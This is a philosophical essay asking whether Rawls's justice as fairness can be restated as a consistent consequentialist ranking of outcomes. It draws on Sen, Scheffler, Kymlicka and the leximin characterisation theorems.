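# Can Rawls's theory of justice be restated as a form of consequentialism?

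## What do Rawls's theory and consequentialism each claim?

In 1971 the American political philosopher John Rawls published a theory of justice for the main institutions of a democratic society, which he called "justice as fairness". He mainly opposed utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that yields the largest total, or average, well-being. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that he wanted a systematic alternative because he thought utilitarianism was a weak basis for constitutional democracy. In particular, he did not believe it could account for the basic rights and liberties of free and equal citizens. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *John Rawls*, he expected utilitarianism to survive further objections, as it had survived many earlier ones, until someone offered a complete rival theory.

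Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, which holds that what is right depends only on how good the outcomes are, whatever makes them good. It is less clear that Rawls's arguments apply to every form of consequentialism, and his difference principle gives some reason for doubt. It requires economic inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which looks like the goal of making the worst position in society as good as possible. Rawls grants that it is "strictly speaking, a maximizing principle". Yet in *Justice as Fairness*, published thirty years after his first book, Rawls (2001) maintained that although the principle uses the idea of maximizing, it is "essentially a principle of reciprocity". Whether his theory has a consequentialist version depends a good deal on which of these two descriptions is more fundamental.

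### The two principles and their order

Rawls reworded his principles several times. In the 2001 version, the first principle gives every citizen "the same indefeasible claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", provided that everyone else can have the same scheme. (An indefeasible claim is one that nothing can cancel.) The second principle puts two conditions on social and economic inequalities. They must be attached to positions "open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity", and they must work "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society", a condition known as the difference principle.

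Rawls gives priority to a list of basic liberties, not to liberty in general. The list includes freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote and take part in politics, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. It does not include, for instance, the right to own a factory. Rawls earlier promised each person "the most extensive total system" of liberties. As Gilabert (2015) recounts in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, he dropped that phrase in response to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, partly to make clear that only particular liberties count and partly because liberties can clash, so the most a society can do is protect the central range of each. The change matters for a consequentialist reading because "most extensive" sounds like a quantity for society to maximize, while "adequate" sounds like a standard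 for it to meet.

Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. In Gilabert's example, Sarah and Maria are equally talented and motivated, but Sarah's parents can pay for an excellent private school and Maria's cannot. If Sarah ends up better qualified for that reason alone, the society is unjust, even if every employer hires strictly on merit.

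The difference principle then deals with the inequalities that remain. Rawls compares people who start life in the entrepreneurial class with people who start as unskilled workers and have worse prospects. He argues that this inequality is justified only if the workers would be even worse off without it, perhaps because higher rewards encourage investment and innovation that benefit them. Anyone defending the inequality has to show something of this kind, and Rawls does not claim that it is true of any actual economy.

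Rawls ranks these requirements. Equal liberty comes before the whole of the second principle, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. He calls this order lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Society turns to a later principle only when it has fully met the earlier ones, so no economic gain can justify the loss of a basic liberty. A government may not take the vote away from a group because the group would use it to block policies needed for growth, and it may not exempt students from conscription merely because doing so fills the army efficiently while still training a skilled workforce. Rawls limits the priority of liberty to reasonably favorable conditions, meaning roughly that a society could run free institutions if it had the political will.

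He also says that a lexical order can be seen as "a sequence of constrained maximum principles", in which one maximizes on each principle subject to fully satisfying the ones before it. A consequentialist will welcome this description, but it does not explain why the principles should come in this order.

### What the principles govern, and how Rawls argues for them

The principles apply to what Rawls calls the basic structure, a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. It includes the constitution, the law of property, the organization of the economy and, in some form, the family. Rawls starts there because these institutions shape people's aims, characters and chances from birth. The principles apply to churches, universities and parents only indirectly, as limits on what they may do. A church may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them, and the difference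 principle does not govern how parents divide their money among their children.

Rawls's main argument for the principles is a thought experiment, the original position. People who represent the citizens of a society must agree on the principles that will regulate it from then on. A veil of ignorance hides from them the class, race, sex and talents of those they represent, and even their values and religion, though they keep general knowledge of subjects such as psychology and economics. Nobody can then tailor a principle to a particular group's advantage. The agreement is hypothetical, and it binds nobody to anything new. Its purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, is to help people discover what their own convictions about fairness already commit them to. (Whether the parties would in fact choose the difference principle is a long-running dispute.)

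A principle about the least advantaged needs some measure of advantage. Rawls rejects happiness and the satisfaction of desires for this purpose and uses primary goods, the things that citizens need whatever they want to do with their lives. Rawls lists five kinds:

- the basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
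- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that all citizens have equal rights

Once everybody has equal liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the income class that can expect the smallest share of primary goods over a whole life. The phrase refers to a position, not a fixed set of people. Different people may be at the bottom under different economic systems, and Rawls compares the bottom positions, whoever fills them.

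### Utilitarianism in three parts

Consequentialism is a much less specific doctrine than Rawls's theory. David Cummiskey's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes it as the view that the goodness of results is the most basic moral consideration. One can apply it to single acts or, as is relevant for Rawls, to rules or institutions. It has no fixed account of what is good, so consequentialists can hold different views about this. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classical utilitarians, counted pleasure and the absence of pain as good. Others count the satisfaction of desires, and pluralists hold that friendship, creativity, art or even ecosystems are good in themselves.

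Classic utilitarianism is therefore a combination of separate claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, and one can accept some and reject others. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen divided these claims in a way that suits the case of Rawls particularly well. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, give three components. Consequentialism is the claim that actions should be chosen by the states of affairs that result from them. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's well-being. Sum-ranking is the claim that two states of affairs should be compared by adding up the well-being in each.

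Sen and Williams think of these components as successive restrictions on what one may take into account. Suppose a society has a million members. We could know many things about them, such as who may vote, who is in prison and who made promises to whom. Welfarism reduces all this to a million numbers, one for each person's well-being. Sum-ranking adds those numbers into a single total. Under consequentialism, that total then determines which laws the society should have. Voting rights and prison sentences still matter on this view, but only through their effect on the total.

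A theory can reject sum-ranking and keep consequentialism and welfarism. In an example from the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, one person lives at well-being level 10 and another at level 2, or else both live at level 5. The first arrangement has the larger total, 12 against 10, but somebody who thinks that the distribution of well-being affects how good an outcome is may well call the second one better. That person can still be a consequentialist and choose institutions entirely by their outcomes. Economists commonly go further and judge a state of affairs by the well-being of its worst-off member alone, and Sen and Williams cite this criterion as a case of consequentialism with welfarism but without sum-ranking. Its users often credit it to Rawls, but Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that Rawls, unlike them, judges by primary goods rather than well-being.

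A consequentialist can also reject welfarism. Sen and Williams imagine a man who would rather not read a certain book, and who wishes even more strongly that a certain woman should not read it. If only the strength of desires counts, his wish about her reading weighs more than his wish about his own. Most people would say that he has some claim to decide what he reads and none to decide what she reads. Someone who accepts this and gives extra weight to wishes about one's own life when assessing outcomes has given up welfarism, but can still hold that the best outcome determines the right choice. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), Sen criticizes utilitarianism in this way throughout, without disputing consequentialism.

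Two of Rawls's best-known departures from utilitarianism are his rejection of sum-ranking, which adds up people's welfare, and of welfarism, which measures how well people are doing by their happiness. These do not by themselves take him outside consequentialism, because a theory could reject both and still be consequentialist. One example is a theory on which society should make the smallest share of primary goods as large as possible. If anything does take Rawls outside consequentialism, it must be his view of how the right and the good are related. He explains this view by contrasting his theory with "teleological" theories, which define the good without using the idea of right and then define the right as maximizing that good.

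### Two societies

A simple example illustrates the disagreement over distribution. A society has two groups of equal size and can arrange its economy in one of two ways. The first, Society A, puts everyone in the worse-off group at level 10 and everyone in the better-off group at level 40, or (10, 40) for short. The second, Society B, gives (9, 80). Both secure equal liberties and fair opportunity. Because no third arrangement is possible, the people at 80 cannot compensate the people at 9.

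The difference principle favors A, because the worse-off group has 10 there and 9 in B. Maximizing the sum favors B, by 89 to 50, and so does maximizing the average if the population is fixed. Moving from A to B takes one unit per head from the worse-off group and gives forty to the better-off group.

A still ranks higher under the difference principle if the 80 is replaced with 8,000. Ranking societies by their sums would put one with (1, 90) above even B, since 91 is more than 89. Sen argues in *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974) that the Rawlsian rule leaves out the size of gains and losses, that utilitarianism leaves out how well off people are to begin with, and that both omissions are serious.

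Unless another measure is named, the numbers stand for levels of well-being. This is for convenience. Rawls himself compares people by their primary goods, and two people with the same primary goods can differ in well-being. Sen gives the example of a disabled person who gets half as much well-being from any given income as someone else does. At equal incomes this person is worse off in well-being, but an index of income ranks the two as equal. Rawls also has doubts about numerical examples like these. He wants a principle for inequalities that could really arise in democratic regimes, and he is not much troubled if it gives odd results in cases that are merely conceivable.

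The rule that picks A has a simple form, maximin, and a more refined one, leximin. Maximin chooses the option whose worst position is best. It ranks (10, 40) and (10, 60) equally because the worst position is the same in both. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on, so it selects (10, 60). Rawls calls the refined version the lexical difference principle but expects never to need it, because he thinks that when the better off stand to gain a great deal, there will surely be some way to let the worse off gain too. He avoids calling his principle "maximin" because economists use that word for a rule of choice under great uncertainty, and he does not want readers to conclude that the difference principle rests on an extreme fear of risk.

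### Three tests of coherence

A consequentialist theory that resembles Rawls's is easy to write down, but it must pass three tests to count as coherent.

The first is consistency. The theory must be able to compare any two options, and its comparisons must not run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It must also handle risk, because real choices of institutions are never between guaranteed results. A society may have to decide between a constitution that is certain to produce A and one that has an even chance of producing B or something worse. A lexical order can be consistent, as the order of words in a dictionary is. But many standard methods for dealing with risk assume a continuous numerical scale, and Rawls notes that in general no such scale can represent a lexical order, since the smallest difference on the first principle overrides the largest on the second.

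The second test is unity, which requires a single rationale for all the parts. Listing Rawls's principles in order and calling outcomes better the more fully they satisfy them gives a ranking but no reason for it. Rawls made a similar complaint about the position he thought most people end up holding, a principle of utility restricted "in certain ad hoc ways" to avoid its worst results. He did not call this position irrational, but he hoped for something better, and he presents his own principles as the terms on which free and equal people could fairly agree to cooperate. A consequentialist version needs one account of what makes outcomes good, and that account should explain the liberties, the opportunities, the concern for the worst off and the order of priority among them.

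The third test is fidelity, which means that the restatement must keep Rawls's principles and their order. Rawls is firm that the principles "work in tandem and apply as a unit", and that nobody can take the difference principle seriously apart from the liberties and opportunities that come before it. A theory that required only raising the lowest income would therefore fail. Rawls is more flexible about the difference principle itself. He writes that democratic equality requires "something like" it, because there may be similar alternatives, and he concedes that the case for it is less evident than the case for the principles that precede it. A restatement that slightly changes the difference principle therefore departs less from Rawls than one that lets a government trade basic liberties for income.

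## Does Rawls's own definition rule out a consequentialist version?

In two early sections of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls contrasts his theory with classical utilitarianism and explains how he relates the right to the good. Following the American moral philosopher William Frankena, he defines a teleological theory as one in which the good is defined without using the idea of right and is then to be maximized. Rawls sees the appeal of such theories, because people naturally think of rationality as maximizing something, and in morals the obvious thing to maximize is the good.

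Rawls calls a definition of the good independent if it lets us pick out good things by common sense, as a separate class of judgments, and rank them without relying on any standard of right. Pleasure meets this condition, since we can tell that a toothache is worse than a warm bath without having any opinion about justice. Rawls thinks a good distribution does not meet it, because distribution "falls under the concept of right as one intuitively understands it". If a theory counts the distribution of goods as itself a good, to be maximized along with the others, then its account of the good includes part of the right, and "we no longer have a teleological view in the classical sense".

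Rawls defines a deontological theory as one that is not teleological. Such a theory either does not specify the good independently of the right, or does not treat the right as whatever maximizes the good. He says his own theory is deontological in the second sense. People in the original position would choose equal liberty and limits on economic inequalities, and he sees no reason to expect institutions built on those principles to maximize the good. If they did, it would be a coincidence. He adds that being deontological does not mean ignoring consequences. "All ethical doctrines worth our attention take consequences into account in judging rightness", he writes, and one that did not would be crazy.

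### What the argument excludes

The argument works against classical utilitarianism, its intended target. Rawls assumes in a parenthesis, as the utilitarians do, that the good is the satisfaction of rational desire. If the numbers in the two societies from before, A at (10, 40) and B at (9, 80), measure satisfaction, then B contains more of it, but the difference principle selects A. Rawls's principles therefore do not maximize satisfaction, and nobody who accepts them can be a classical utilitarian. Much the same is true of other goods that we can define without referring to the right, such as the achievements in art and science that perfectionists want to maximize.

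But the parenthesis matters. Suppose someone thinks A is the better outcome because the worse-off group has more in it, and concludes that society should choose A for that reason. By Rawls's definition she is not a teleologist, since distribution figures in her account of the good. She is still a consequentialist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also classifies such views as consequentialist. On its account, she would remain a consequentialist even if she counted the absence of rights violations among the good things to maximize, as long as she thought actions right only insofar as they maximize those things.

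Oddly, Rawls's terminology makes her a deontologist. The label covers a very mixed group:

| Theory | Does it define the good without the right? | Does it tell us to produce the most good? | Teleological in Rawls's sense? | Consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequentialism that counts distribution as a good | No, according to Rawls | Yes | No | Yes |
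| A duty to share satisfaction equally, whatever the total | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rawls's own theory, as he understands it | No | No | No | No |

So Rawls's definition rules out a consequentialist version of his theory only if that version belongs in the first row of the table. His objection that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons does not depend on the definition. His remark about consequences gives little support to either side, because any sensible deontologist would share his concern for the worst off.

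Distribution also may not belong to the right at all. Suppose a drought that nobody caused and nobody can relieve leaves one valley at level 10 and the next at level 2. Some people will think that things would have been better, and not only for the second valley, if both had been at 5, without thinking that anybody acted wrongly. If they can make this judgment without any standard of right, a good distribution meets Rawls's own test for an independent good, and a theory that maximizes it is teleological. Many people do not share the intuition, and I don't expect Rawls's definition to persuade anyone either way, but the theory is consequentialist on both views.

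The choice of measure is more awkward for the consequentialist. In the preface to his revised edition, Rawls explains that his account of primary goods depends on a moral conception of the person. Seleme (2004), in *¿Puede el utilitarismo ser deontológico?* ("Can utilitarianism be deontological?"), uses the list of primary goods as an example of a conception of the good that ideas about right have already shaped. Reidy (2014), in *Deontological vs. teleological theories*, accordingly holds that Rawls's theory is deontological on both available grounds, although Rawls claimed only one. Kędziora (2021), in *Czy Rawlsowska koncepcja justice as fairness jest deontologiczna?*, says that the theory is undoubtedly deontological, but that it is much less obvious in which sense.

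A consequentialist who measures outcomes in primary goods inherits this dependence on the right. This isn't a contradiction, but it means she can no longer claim to derive all of the right from a good defined independently of it. She would also be reasoning in a circle if she said that an outcome is better because it is more just, and that institutions are just because they produce better outcomes. Ranking outcomes by the worst-off group's share of primary goods avoids this, because anyone with the list of goods can measure that share without first knowing what justice requires.

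### Scheffler's distribution-sensitive consequentialism

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes several theories of this kind in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He says a consequentialist theory ranks overall states of affairs from best to worst from an impersonal standpoint, so that the ranking is the same for everyone, and then requires each person to produce the highest-ranked state available. He is writing about individual acts, though he thinks his main arguments could be adapted to other forms of consequentialism.

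The division is useful because two familiar complaints about utilitarianism concern different components. Some critics say that it leaves people no room for their own projects. They object to the requirement always to produce the best outcome, which is part of every consequentialist theory. Others say that utilitarianism would sacrifice a few people for a larger total of well-being. A consequentialist can meet this objection by ranking outcomes differently, because it concerns only the ranking.

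Scheffler's first example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who outlined it in a 1973 article on Rawls. It is a form of leximin that compares groups and also counts the people in them. If the worst-off group has the same position in two outcomes, the outcome with fewer people in that group is better. If the outcomes also tie on that number, we compare the next worst-off group.

If two societies are the same size and nobody in either is below level 10, the one with fewer people at that level is better. A society with twenty people at level 10 is therefore better than one with thirty, however well off the people at the top of the second society are.

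Scheffler calls this view "pluralistic lexical consequentialism". It is pluralistic because it holds that people have many kinds of aims, and that these don't reduce to a single quantity such as pleasure. It follows Rawls in taking a person's good to be the successful pursuit of a rational plan of life, and it compares people by an objective standard, for which Scanlon suggests primary goods. Scheffler finds its account of a person's good, its measure and its lexical structure closer to those of the difference principle than to those of utilitarianism. It would also never permit neglecting the misery of a few people to increase the total good.

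He does not recommend it, however, because he finds it implausibly rigid. It would favor a very slight gain for the worst-off group even when the same effort could do much more for people nearly as badly off. He prefers what he calls "distributive consequentialism", which gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, without giving the worst off absolute priority. The two theories can rank A and B differently. On the lexical view, A is always better. Moving from A to B takes one unit from each person in the worse-off group and gives forty to each person in the better-off group, so on the distributive view A is better only if a unit at the bottom counts for more than forty times as much as a unit at the top. If we replace the 80 with 8,000, it has to count for more than 7,960 times as much. Scheffler admits that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and calls the questions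 "enormously complex and messy".

Uncertain outcomes raise a further difficulty, which Scheffler credits to the philosopher David Lewis. We can use a lexical ranking to judge which of two outcomes is better, but not to choose when we know only their probabilities. Scheffler suggests a lexical rule here too, first maximizing the expected position of the worst off. Under this rule, a policy with an even chance of putting the worst-off group at 0 or at 22 beats one that guarantees them 10, because its expected value for them is 11. Some people who like maximin will not welcome this result.

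Scheffler's examples show that a consequentialist theory can include something very like the difference principle. But they are not restatements of Rawls's theory, because neither puts equal liberty or fair opportunity ahead of economic gains. By the test of fidelity, that is a larger omission than softening the difference principle would be.

### Can a maximizing theory start from equal respect?

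The political philosopher Will Kymlicka criticized Rawls's classification itself in his 1988 article *Rawls on Teleology and Deontology*. He argued that Rawls and the utilitarians do not really disagree about whether the right or the good comes first, because there are two ways to arrive at utilitarianism.

One argument for utilitarianism begins with valuable states of affairs. We should bring about the best state, which is the one with the most well-being, and we count everyone's interests equally to find out which one that is. The other argument begins with people. As Seleme reconstructs it, everyone has a right to be treated as equally important, respecting this right means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, and the right action is therefore the one that maximizes utility. Here maximization occurs only "as a by-product" of a fair procedure (Kymlicka, quoted in Eyal 2014, *Non-Consequentialist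 Utilitarianism*). Kymlicka, who is not a utilitarian, argues that if utilitarianism can have a deontological basis, its faults cannot all come from being teleological.

Some utilitarians argue this way. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Hare (1984) found it "rather mysterious" that critics who insist on a right to equal concern object when utilitarians show that concern by giving equal weight to equal interests.

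The political philosopher Samuel Freeman defended Rawls against Kymlicka in 1994, and Seleme did so in 2004. Seleme distinguishes utilitarianism as the standard that makes institutions right from utilitarianism as a procedure for finding out which ones are right. Rawls is discussing the standard. He requires principles of justice to be final, meaning that nobody can appeal to anything higher. This creates some difficulty for Kymlicka, whichever standard he treats as final. If it is equal respect, then adding up satisfactions is only a method of applying that standard, and we should abandon the method wherever it fails to show equal respect. If it is utility, then the right is once again whatever maximizes a good defined independently of the right.

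A concession by Rawls supports Seleme. Rawls allows that, for all he has shown at that stage of the book, people in the original position might choose a principle of utility, in which case the contract would provide "a deeper and more roundabout justification of utilitarianism". (Eyal thinks this is more or less what happens.) The principle would still be utilitarian even though its basis was a fair agreement. Rawls evidently classifies principles by what they require of society, not by people's reasons for adopting them.

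For a consequentialist version of Rawls, though, the reasons matter. Eyal points out that Kymlicka seems to have a demanding definition of consequentialism in mind, on which acts must be right *because* they have the best consequences. Eyal illustrates the difference with a strange case. Suppose that right acts are right because they are virtuous, and that God, unknown to everybody, rewards each one by making the whole world better. All right acts would then have the best consequences, but a person who believed this would not seem to be a consequentialist. (Eyal adds that Kymlicka should in fairness apply the same "because" to utilitarianism, and then the people he calls deontological utilitarians would not be utilitarians.)

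Somebody could construct a ranking of outcomes that always puts Rawls's preferred institutions on top. Rawls could accept that it does so but deny that it explains why those institutions are just. He would say that they are just because free and equal people could agree to them. A consequentialist has to claim, beyond the match, that the institutions are right because their outcomes are good.

Ronzoni (2010), in *Teleology, deontology, and the priority of the right*, thinks that much of this literature has confused separate distinctions, particularly Rawls's contrast between teleological and deontological theories and the contrast between consequentialist and nonconsequentialist ones. These contrasts differ, since the second row of the table above is deontological for Rawls but consequentialist for nearly everyone else. A theory can also be teleological without being consequentialist, if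 "teleological" is used more broadly than Rawls uses it. The encyclopedia entry *Teleological Ethics* mentions Aristotle and other ancient philosophers, who derived all moral requirements from a final end, a flourishing life, but whose theories are often not classed as consequentialist.

### The priority of right

Ronzoni also argues that a theory can be deontological without giving the right priority over the good. The priority of right adds something that the definition of teleology leaves out, and Rawls introduces it with an example about discrimination.

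Suppose that 900 people enjoy seeing 100 others with fewer liberties than themselves. Each of the 900 gains one unit of satisfaction and each of the 100 loses five, so the gains total 900 and the losses 500. A utilitarian will probably object that discrimination does other damage, and will usually be correct, but she still has to count the 900 units of gain. Rawls does not count them, because people in the original position accept equal liberty before they know what they will enjoy, and so agree in advance not to press claims that violate it. Someone who later finds that they enjoy seeing others with fewer liberties "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment". More generally, interests that require the violation of justice "have no value", so there is nothing to weigh against justice.

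Freeman similarly understands the priority of right as a claim about "the desires and interests moral agents can take into account" (quoted in the blog post *The Priority of the Right Over the Good*, 2010). The priority of right still allows a theory of justice to use ideas of the good. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) calls it a misunderstanding to think that a liberal theory may use only instrumental ideas of the good.

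A ranking of outcomes can easily copy this. One way is to keep satisfaction as the measure but give unjust satisfactions a value of zero, which changes the total in the example from plus 400 to minus 500. This requires knowing already which satisfactions are unjust, so the good is no longer independent of the right. But a consequentialist who counts distribution has probably given up that independence anyway. She still has to explain why a pleasure that feels like any other should add nothing to the value of the outcome.

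Ranking outcomes by primary goods works better. Such a ranking does not count anybody's enjoyment, so it needs no special rule for malicious enjoyment. The 100 lose liberties, which are primary goods, and the 900 gain none. This is true even if the 900 act to enhance their own self-respect, as Rawls imagines some people doing when they subject others to a lesser liberty. The primary good is only the *social basis* of self-respect, and nobody gains public recognition as an equal by taking rights away from other people.

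Rawls also wants the priority of right to limit the kinds of people that institutions produce, so a just basic structure must not encourage attitudes contrary to the principles of justice. Utilitarians discourage some desires too, but which ones depends on the circumstances, whereas Rawls builds the limits into his first principles. A consequentialist can also build them in if her ranking of outcomes already gives liberty and the worst off the priority they are due.

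A consequentialist would find it harder to copy Rawls's reason for giving the right priority over the good. On Ronzoni's interpretation, Rawls wants to stay neutral between different accounts of what is ultimately valuable. Scheffler's consequentialist ranks states of affairs by which is best all things considered, and that is not a neutral question. Eyal mentions animal welfare, species diversity and human excellence as things that might make an outcome better without making Rawls's institutions any more just. If one constitution would save a thousand species but leave the poorest citizens slightly worse off, it might well rank higher all things considered, but not under the difference principle. The consequentialist could rank outcomes only by the primary goods that citizens receive, and call the top-ranked outcome the best for the purposes of political institutions. This preserves neutrality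 but weakens the appeal of consequentialism. Much of that appeal, as Scheffler says, comes from the thought that one may always do what would lead to the best outcome overall, and a restricted ranking no longer identifies that outcome.

In other cases, nobody's unjust desires are at stake. Suppose a government could prevent a coup by imprisoning one innocent dissident, and the coup's leaders would otherwise imprison five. An impersonal ranking that treats every wrongful imprisonment as equally bad favors imprisoning the one. Many people think the government must not do it. Scheffler calls this kind of prohibition an "agent-centred restriction", meaning that it sometimes forbids a person to produce the best outcome, whatever impersonal ranking is used. He considers such restrictions central to most deontological theories, and finds it surprisingly hard to say what justifies them. If the priority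 of right includes such a restriction on governments, a theory cannot reproduce that priority just by giving unjust desires no value.

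## Can Rawls's principles be written as a consistent ranking of outcomes?

Neither of Scheffler's theories puts equal liberty or fair opportunity ahead of economic gains, but a consequentialist can construct a ranking of outcomes that does. She can treat each outcome as a whole society and describe it by its basic liberties, its opportunities and the prospects of each social position, measured in primary goods over a lifetime. For simplicity, suppose that the positions are groups of equal size. She then compares any two societies in three steps:

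1. If one has a better scheme of basic liberties, it is the better society.
2. If they tie on liberties, the one with fairer opportunity is better.
3. If they also tie on opportunity, leximin applied to their prospects decides.

Add a third society, C, to societies A and B from before. It is richer than either, but its government bans a minority religion.

| Society | Equal basic liberties? | Fair opportunity? | Prospects | Total |
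|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | (10, 40) | 50 |
| B | Yes | Yes | (9, 80) | 89 |
| C | No | Yes | (20, 100) | 120 |

The ranking puts A first, B second and C last, the reverse of their order by total. C comes last even though its worse-off group has twice as much as A's. A fourth society with prospects of (15, 60) and all the basic liberties would come between B and C if only people from certain families could get the best jobs.

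### Can the ranking run in a circle?

A consistent ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for every pair of societies, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. The three-step ranking has both properties if each of its steps does.

The ranking is complete because each step either puts one society ahead or ties the two, and societies that tie at every step are equally good. To show that it is also transitive, suppose that X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z. If all three tie at every step, X and Z are equally good. Otherwise, there is a first step at which they do not all tie. X cannot be behind Y at that step, because they tie at every earlier step and X would then be worse overall. Y cannot be behind Z, for the same reason.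 At least one of these two pairs does not tie, so X is ahead of Z at that step, and therefore overall.

Making each step complete is harder than it may seem. Suppose one society has elections but no free press, a second has a free press but no elections, and a third has elections and fair trials but no free press. The third has better liberties than the first, since it has the same ones and more, but neither is easy to compare with the second. Suppose we treat "hard to compare" as a tie and go on to the economy, where the worst-off groups have 12, 11 and 10 respectively. The ranking is then circular, because the first society beats the second and the second beats the third on the economy, while the third beats the first on liberties.

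Rawls's later wording, which gives everyone a claim to a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties, suggests a way to avoid this. A society either has an adequate scheme or it does not. A test with only two results is bound to be complete and transitive, but it is crude, because a society that censors one newspaper ties with a society that keeps slaves. The consequentialist will probably want a few grades of failure. (She must also decide whether governments should promote liberty or simply respect it.)

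The third step also has a problem. Most writers identify the difference principle with leximin, but Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) that Rawls's own version was looser. He thought of the least advantaged as a group, perhaps everyone with less than half the median income. The group would have absolute priority over everyone else, but gains and losses within it could offset each other.

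Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that it is hard to rank outcomes consistently by how the least advantaged group fares if the group's boundary depends on how much other people have. Suppose the least advantaged are those with less than the average, and three people could have (4, 6, 20), (3, 4, 4) or (2, 18, 20). In (4, 6, 20) the average is 10, so the first two people belong to the group. Someone who allows trade-offs within the group will probably prefer (2, 18, 20), because the first person loses only 2 and the second gains 12. But (3, 4, 4) is better than (2, 18, 20), because only the first person is below average in either, and that person has 3 instead of 2. And (4, 6, 20) is better than (3, 4, 4), because only the first two people are below average in either, and both have more in (4, 6, 20). These preferences form a cycle, so they cannot all belong to one consistent ranking.

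A fixed boundary, such as the minimum for a decent life, avoids the circle, as do some boundaries that depend only on the lowest level. But if the boundary is based on the average, a consistent difference principle can never prefer a society in which the worst-off person has less. Leximin is therefore a safe choice for the consequentialist, even if it is stricter than Rawls intended.

### Why the ranking may have no single number

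Economists usually represent a ranking by a utility function, which assigns a number to every option so that better options get higher numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that some lexical rankings have no such function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes a textbook by Fama and Miller for wrongly claiming that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function.

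No utility function can represent a ranking in which liberty varies continuously and has lexical priority over the prospects of the worst off. Columbia University teaches doctoral students a version of the proof. Suppose such a function exists. For each level of liberty, take one society where the worst off have 1 and another where they have 2. The function gives the second society a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Any society with more liberty gets a number above both, so the gaps for different levels of liberty never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of liberty has a fraction that belongs to it alone. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be put into one numbered list, and no such list can include every point on a continuous scale.

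The difficulty arises only if a continuous quantity has lexical priority over something else. If liberty and opportunity are pass-or-fail tests, and plain maximin replaces leximin, then a single number can represent the ranking. We can rescale the prospects of the worst-off position to lie between 0 and 1, add 1 if the society has fair opportunity, and add 2 if it has the basic liberties. The difficulty returns with leximin, because the second-worst position counts only when the worst positions are exactly equal.

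A consequentialist can pick the best outcome without assigning numbers to outcomes, because she only needs to know which available outcome ranks highest. If she has finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking always has a highest one, or several that tie. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism by a complete and transitive order of possible worlds, without mentioning quantities. The lack of numbers becomes a problem only when a consequentialist is unsure which outcome she will get.

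### What singles out leximin, and what singles out the sum

In the 1970s, economists found a set of conditions that only leximin satisfies. Consequentialists can use these conditions to argue for leximin without relying on a social contract. The crucial condition comes from Peter Hammond's 1976 work. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares the result with a similar one for the sum of utilities.

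They imagine a planner who knows how well off each person would be in every outcome. They assume that her ranking of two outcomes depends only on how well off people are in those two. Three further conditions then leave her with leximin:

- Anonymity: it does not matter who occupies which position, so (10, 40) and (40, 10) are equally good.
- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, so (10, 60) is better than (10, 40).
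- Hammond equity: if a choice affects only two people, and one of them is worse off than the other either way, the better outcome is the one where that person has more. This puts (10, 40) above (9, 80).

Hammond equity covers only conflicts between two people, but together with transitivity it gives the worst-off person priority over any number of others. Moving from (10, 40, 40) to (9, 80, 80) takes 1 from one person and gives two others 40 more each. By Hammond equity, (9.5, 40, 80) is better than (9, 80, 80), because only the first two people are affected and the worse-off one gains. For the same reason, (10, 40, 40) is better than (9.5, 40, 80), where only the first and third are affected. By transitivity, (10, 40, 40) is then better than (9, 80, 80). With a million people at 80, the argument takes a million steps, and each step need only give the worst-off person a millionth of a unit.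 D'Aspremont and Gevers speak of "extremist equity considerations" here, and anyone who finds the conclusion implausible has a good reason to reject the condition.

The sum also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. The remaining condition in their theorem is that the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels, so her ranking must stay the same if we add a constant to one person's numbers in every outcome. If we add 100 to the first person's numbers, A and B become (110, 40) and (109, 80). B's sum is still larger by 39. But leximin switches from favoring A to favoring B, because the second person is now the worse off. A planner who cannot compare levels therefore cannot use leximin.

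Leximin needs comparisons of levels but not of gains. Suppose we relabel the levels 9, 10, 40 and 80 as 9, 50, 60 and 70 for everyone, which keeps their order but changes the distances between them. A changes from (10, 40) to (50, 60), and B from (9, 80) to (9, 70). Leximin still favors A, but the sum, which favored B by 89 to 50, now favors A by 110 to 79. A planner who can compare only levels therefore cannot use the sum. Needing less information could be a reason to prefer leximin, but d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that it is an advantage once we can compare people at all.

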